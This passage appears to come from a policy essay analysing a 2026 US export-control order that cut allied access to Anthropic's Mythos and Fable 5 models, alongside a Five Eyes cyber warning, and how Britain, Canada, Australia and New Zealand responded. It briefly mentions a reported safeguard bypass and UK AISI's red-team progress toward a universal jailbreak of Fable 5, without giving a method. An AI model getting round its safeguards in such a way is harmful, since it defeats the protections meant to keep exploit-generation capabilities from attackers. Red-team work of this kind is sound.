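Documents requested from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency may eventually give a better answer about how the restrictions related to the warning. On June 24, a member of the public asked the agency for its correspondence with Five Eyes partners about the loss of the models, and for any assessment of what the loss meant for the country's defences. *Mythos/Fable Revocation Response* (Marcus, 2026) shows that the agency extended its deadline to August 21 because it needed to consult others. It is not publicly clear whether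 the agency released anything.

The order may have affected when the agencies published their warning or how urgently they worded it. There is no evidence that they wrote it because of the order.

### Whether the US government coordinated the two

The Commerce Department issued the order without interagency review, so its officials are unlikely to have planned it with four foreign agencies.

Britain's reaction also suggests that its government did not know about the order in advance. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, "spent the weekend lobbying the White House" to restore British access. If British officials had been preparing a public message to accompany the order, they would presumably have asked about access sooner.

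The two events had informal links, though. The NSA had reportedly pushed for export controls before Fable 5 came out and had helped check Amazon's findings, so one agency played a part in both events. On June 9 Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, publicly described the team's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The Stack reported that it was not immediately clear whether this had contributed to the order. Even if it had, sharing a technical finding is very different from coordinating an export control with a public warning.

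The copies of the statement published by the Australian and Canadian cyber security agencies use "defence" and "behaviour" but also "organizations", as is usual in Canadian English. A Canadian official may therefore have prepared the common text. That would be slight evidence that the US government didn't commission the warning to support its order, but the spelling can't prove who proposed it.

Coordination is the least likely of the four explanations. If officials had planned the controls and the warning together, they could easily have used the warning to justify the controls to allies, who were complaining about the controls at the time. Instead, the American signatories signed a statement that did not mention the controls.

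### Whether both had the same cause

Agencies in all five countries had reportedly been given access to the Mythos models by June 22. The NSA and CISA had used Mythos Preview, and British intelligence had access through UK AISI. Canada's cyber defence agency had joined Anthropic's trusted-partner programme before the shutdown, according to *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* (Geist, 2026). Information Age reported that Australian security agencies had received a preview version only about two weeks before the order.

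The evidence for New Zealand is weaker. B2B News' *The kill switch is real* cites an article headlined "NZ gets access to hacking Mythos AI", dated June 13, the day the models became unavailable in New Zealand. On June 23, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre said only that it "is accessing frontier AI models" and working with their providers. The centre had already published guidance on frontier AI and was consulting vendors who had tested such models.

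The signatories therefore had reasons for concern that didn't depend on the Commerce Department's actions. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, a report from the news agency AFP, traced public attention to AI hacking back to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos. Reuters took the warning as another sign of officials' growing concern about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work.

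Olivia Shen, a specialist in AI and national security at the University of Sydney, told the Guardian that the latest models were different because they are "very good at generating exploits". Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5 had shown the same thing. That ability would worry both an export control official who feared Chinese intelligence and a cyber defence official who had to protect hospitals.

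A common cause explains why both events happened in the same season better than it explains their exact dates. Amazon's report of a bypass prompted the order, but no comparable event is known to have prompted the warning, and the agencies could have published much the same text in May or July. Still, a common cause is the best supported of the four explanations because it requires no hidden planning and fits what the officials wrote.

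### Whether the order undermined the warning

The agencies told defenders to adopt AI while the strongest model for defensive work was switched off. Three days before Imbordino's name appeared on the statement, some analysts in his agency had learned that they would lose Mythos. Any of the other signatories' organisations that had received Mythos 5 by June 12 had also lost access to it.

The restrictions contradicted the warning less than they seemed to. None of the five practical actions requires a frontier model, and a company that had never enforced strong passwords could do most of what the agencies asked without any AI. Companies that wanted AI could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's models. New Zealand's centre evidently still had access to some AI models, since it described its access in the present tense while both of Anthropic's newest models were offline.

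Many organisations, including the members of Project Glasswing, found flaws faster than they could repair them. The agencies' advice to speed up patching addressed that problem. A company with a long list of unrepaired flaws could still work through it during the 18 days without Mythos 5.

The order made the advice harder to follow for specialists who look for unknown flaws in software that millions of people use, because weaker models were a poor substitute in that work. Garbarino told CyberScoop that the threat made it urgent for federal agencies and infrastructure operators to be able to use "advanced U.S. models" to find flaws before adversaries did. He did not mention the controls, but at the time nobody could use Mythos 5 under Anthropic's normal service.

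The Commerce Department and the cyber agencies gave defenders conflicting signals, but only a small group had to choose between them. These defenders were unusually important, and many worked outside the United States.

### What allies lost

The cut-off affected ordinary users in allied countries first. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot wrote in *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* that researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost both models within hours of the order, with "no warning and no backup plan". Wright (2026), in *A/NZ’s Anthropic sovereignty wake-up call*, reported the same surprise among technology teams in Australian and New Zealand companies. Few of these teams probably lost much finished work, because they had used the models for only three days. They had more reason to worry that they could later lose access to a model they had built a product on.

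Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that companies building on American models would be a step behind if such blocks became frequent.

Cyber defence agencies lost access to Mythos 5 just after receiving it. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get the model for ENISA, its cyber security agency, and had reached an agreement in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Chatham House noted that the EU lost access within days.

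The Australian agencies' loss of access is harder to explain, because Information Age describes their model as a preview version and the June 12 letter named only Mythos 5. Anthropic may have moved the agencies to Mythos 5 on June 9, or stopped offering them the preview. In early July, after the controls had ended, Information Age reported that the agencies still had not regained access to Mythos.

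### How allied governments responded

Britain asked for an exemption for its nationals and companies. According to Stan, a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. A US official called any national exemption "completely illogical" in a New York Post story republished in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). The risk of front companies could explain why the US refused a general exemption, but it would have been a much weaker reason to refuse Horne's centre or UK AISI. There is no report that Britain made a separate request for them.

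Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reported that American officials also indicated they were more likely to lift the controls globally than for particular allies. They lifted them globally two weeks later.

In the House of Lords, Beeban Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security had created a critical vulnerability. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported that the minister who replied, Baroness Lloyd, did not directly answer the point about national security. Lloyd said Britain would build strength in parts of the AI supply chain so that it could offer technologies "that no one else can do without". She argued that Britain would be harder to cut off if other countries depended on it.

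**Canada** reacted more mildly. On June 14, Prime Minister Mark Carney said, "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns*). He said the mistake would be to accept the situation and fail to diversify. Carney was already trying to reduce Canada's dependence on American trade, and the shutdown supported his argument for doing so.

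In its national AI strategy, the Government of Canada similarly promises new alliances among like-minded countries so that Canadians "have choices in the AI tools they use". Geist argued that Canada had concentrated on who controlled its data and overlooked the danger of losing access to the best models. He wanted Canada to use its trade negotiations with the United States to secure equal treatment for Canadian companies or, failing that, priority over other allies. He pointed out that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had called the cyber agency's access to Mythos essential for protecting Canadian institutions.

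Australia signed a non-binding agreement with Anthropic in March, the first under its national AI plan, Basford Canales reported. The agreement covered sharing information about AI progress and promoting safety, but evidently did not protect Australia's access to the models. A spokesperson for the Australian Signals Directorate said the agency remained committed to its "longstanding collaboration on cybersecurity with the US government". Information Age asked two ministers for comment in July but printed no reply.

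**New Zealand** officials appear to have said nothing publicly about the order. Robinson's centre described its programme of work on frontier AI, including access to models, without mentioning that the US government had just withdrawn two of them. B2B News, however, argued that the country's cyber defence agency depended on access that the US could revoke "in an afternoon".

None of the four governments appears to have announced that it would stop using American models. The order mostly strengthened plans that were already under way. For example, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, said that BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others had announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain. According to the report, the cut-off increased the push for such projects, but a consortium of that size is unlikely to have formed in the few days after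 June 12. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026) also described ambitions for sovereign AI abroad as already growing.

Allies also sought access together. At the G7 summit in France on June 15, representatives of several countries spoke to Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" wider access to advanced models, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The partners could have been countries or companies. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted access to be "broad and inclusive", DW reported. RUSI found that the leaders' meeting with the heads of the AI companies produced nothing conclusive. In July, the European Commission published a plan that includes structured ways to get secure access to advanced models, the German Marshall Fund wrote.

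British access remained uncertain even after the controls ended. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* identified the model as Mythos 5.1 and reported that Anthropic gave similar American organisations access to it. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. These reports concern a single release and do not show that the US government asked Anthropic to withhold it. But an agreement with Washington alone would not have guaranteed Britain access.

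The dispute seems to have done less damage to relations among the cyber agencies. The German Marshall Fund credits years of joint operations and shared intelligence for the trust that remained between American and European specialists. The Five Eyes agencies published a joint statement during the shutdown, which supports that view.

### Buying time and preparing for the spread

Export controls on a model are meant to gain time. The Five Eyes officials, by contrast, wrote that adversaries already use AI and that "breaches will occur", so organisations should prepare to contain them whichever model the attacker has.

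The controls gained very little time. They kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days, while open models had been running about six to eight months behind the frontier, according to CyberScoop. Taking an American model offline does not slow a Chinese laboratory training its own. Chatham House argued that restrictions cannot fully stop the technology from spreading, and that blocking a model around its release does not slow development at the frontier. Shen similarly told the Guardian that "the next Mythos or the next Fable is just around the corner", possibly from another state.

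The agencies' approach also has a timing problem, because they warned of a change within months, but a hospital or water company may need years to replace its old systems. Shen told CNN that small and medium-sized businesses that had invested too little in security would be "basically like sitting ducks". A delay of several months would be valuable to them if a government could achieve one. RUSI worried that attention to frontier models would distract from basic measures such as authentication and protection against phishing. Most of the Five Eyes officials' advice was also about such measures.

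The two policies are therefore compatible in principle. A government can keep a dangerous model from the public while giving it to people who repair software, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. The June 12 letter conflicted with the agencies' advice because it cut off defenders as well as potential attackers. The June 26 exemption fixed this only for selected American organisations.

The German Marshall Fund argued that controls on frontier AI cannot work without allies, because countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain. It considered existing export control groups too slow because they decide by consensus, and proposed a smaller coalition with common rules on access and safety. The Five Eyes countries would be natural early members because they already trust one another with secret intelligence, but in June Lutnick's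 list included no British, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand defenders.
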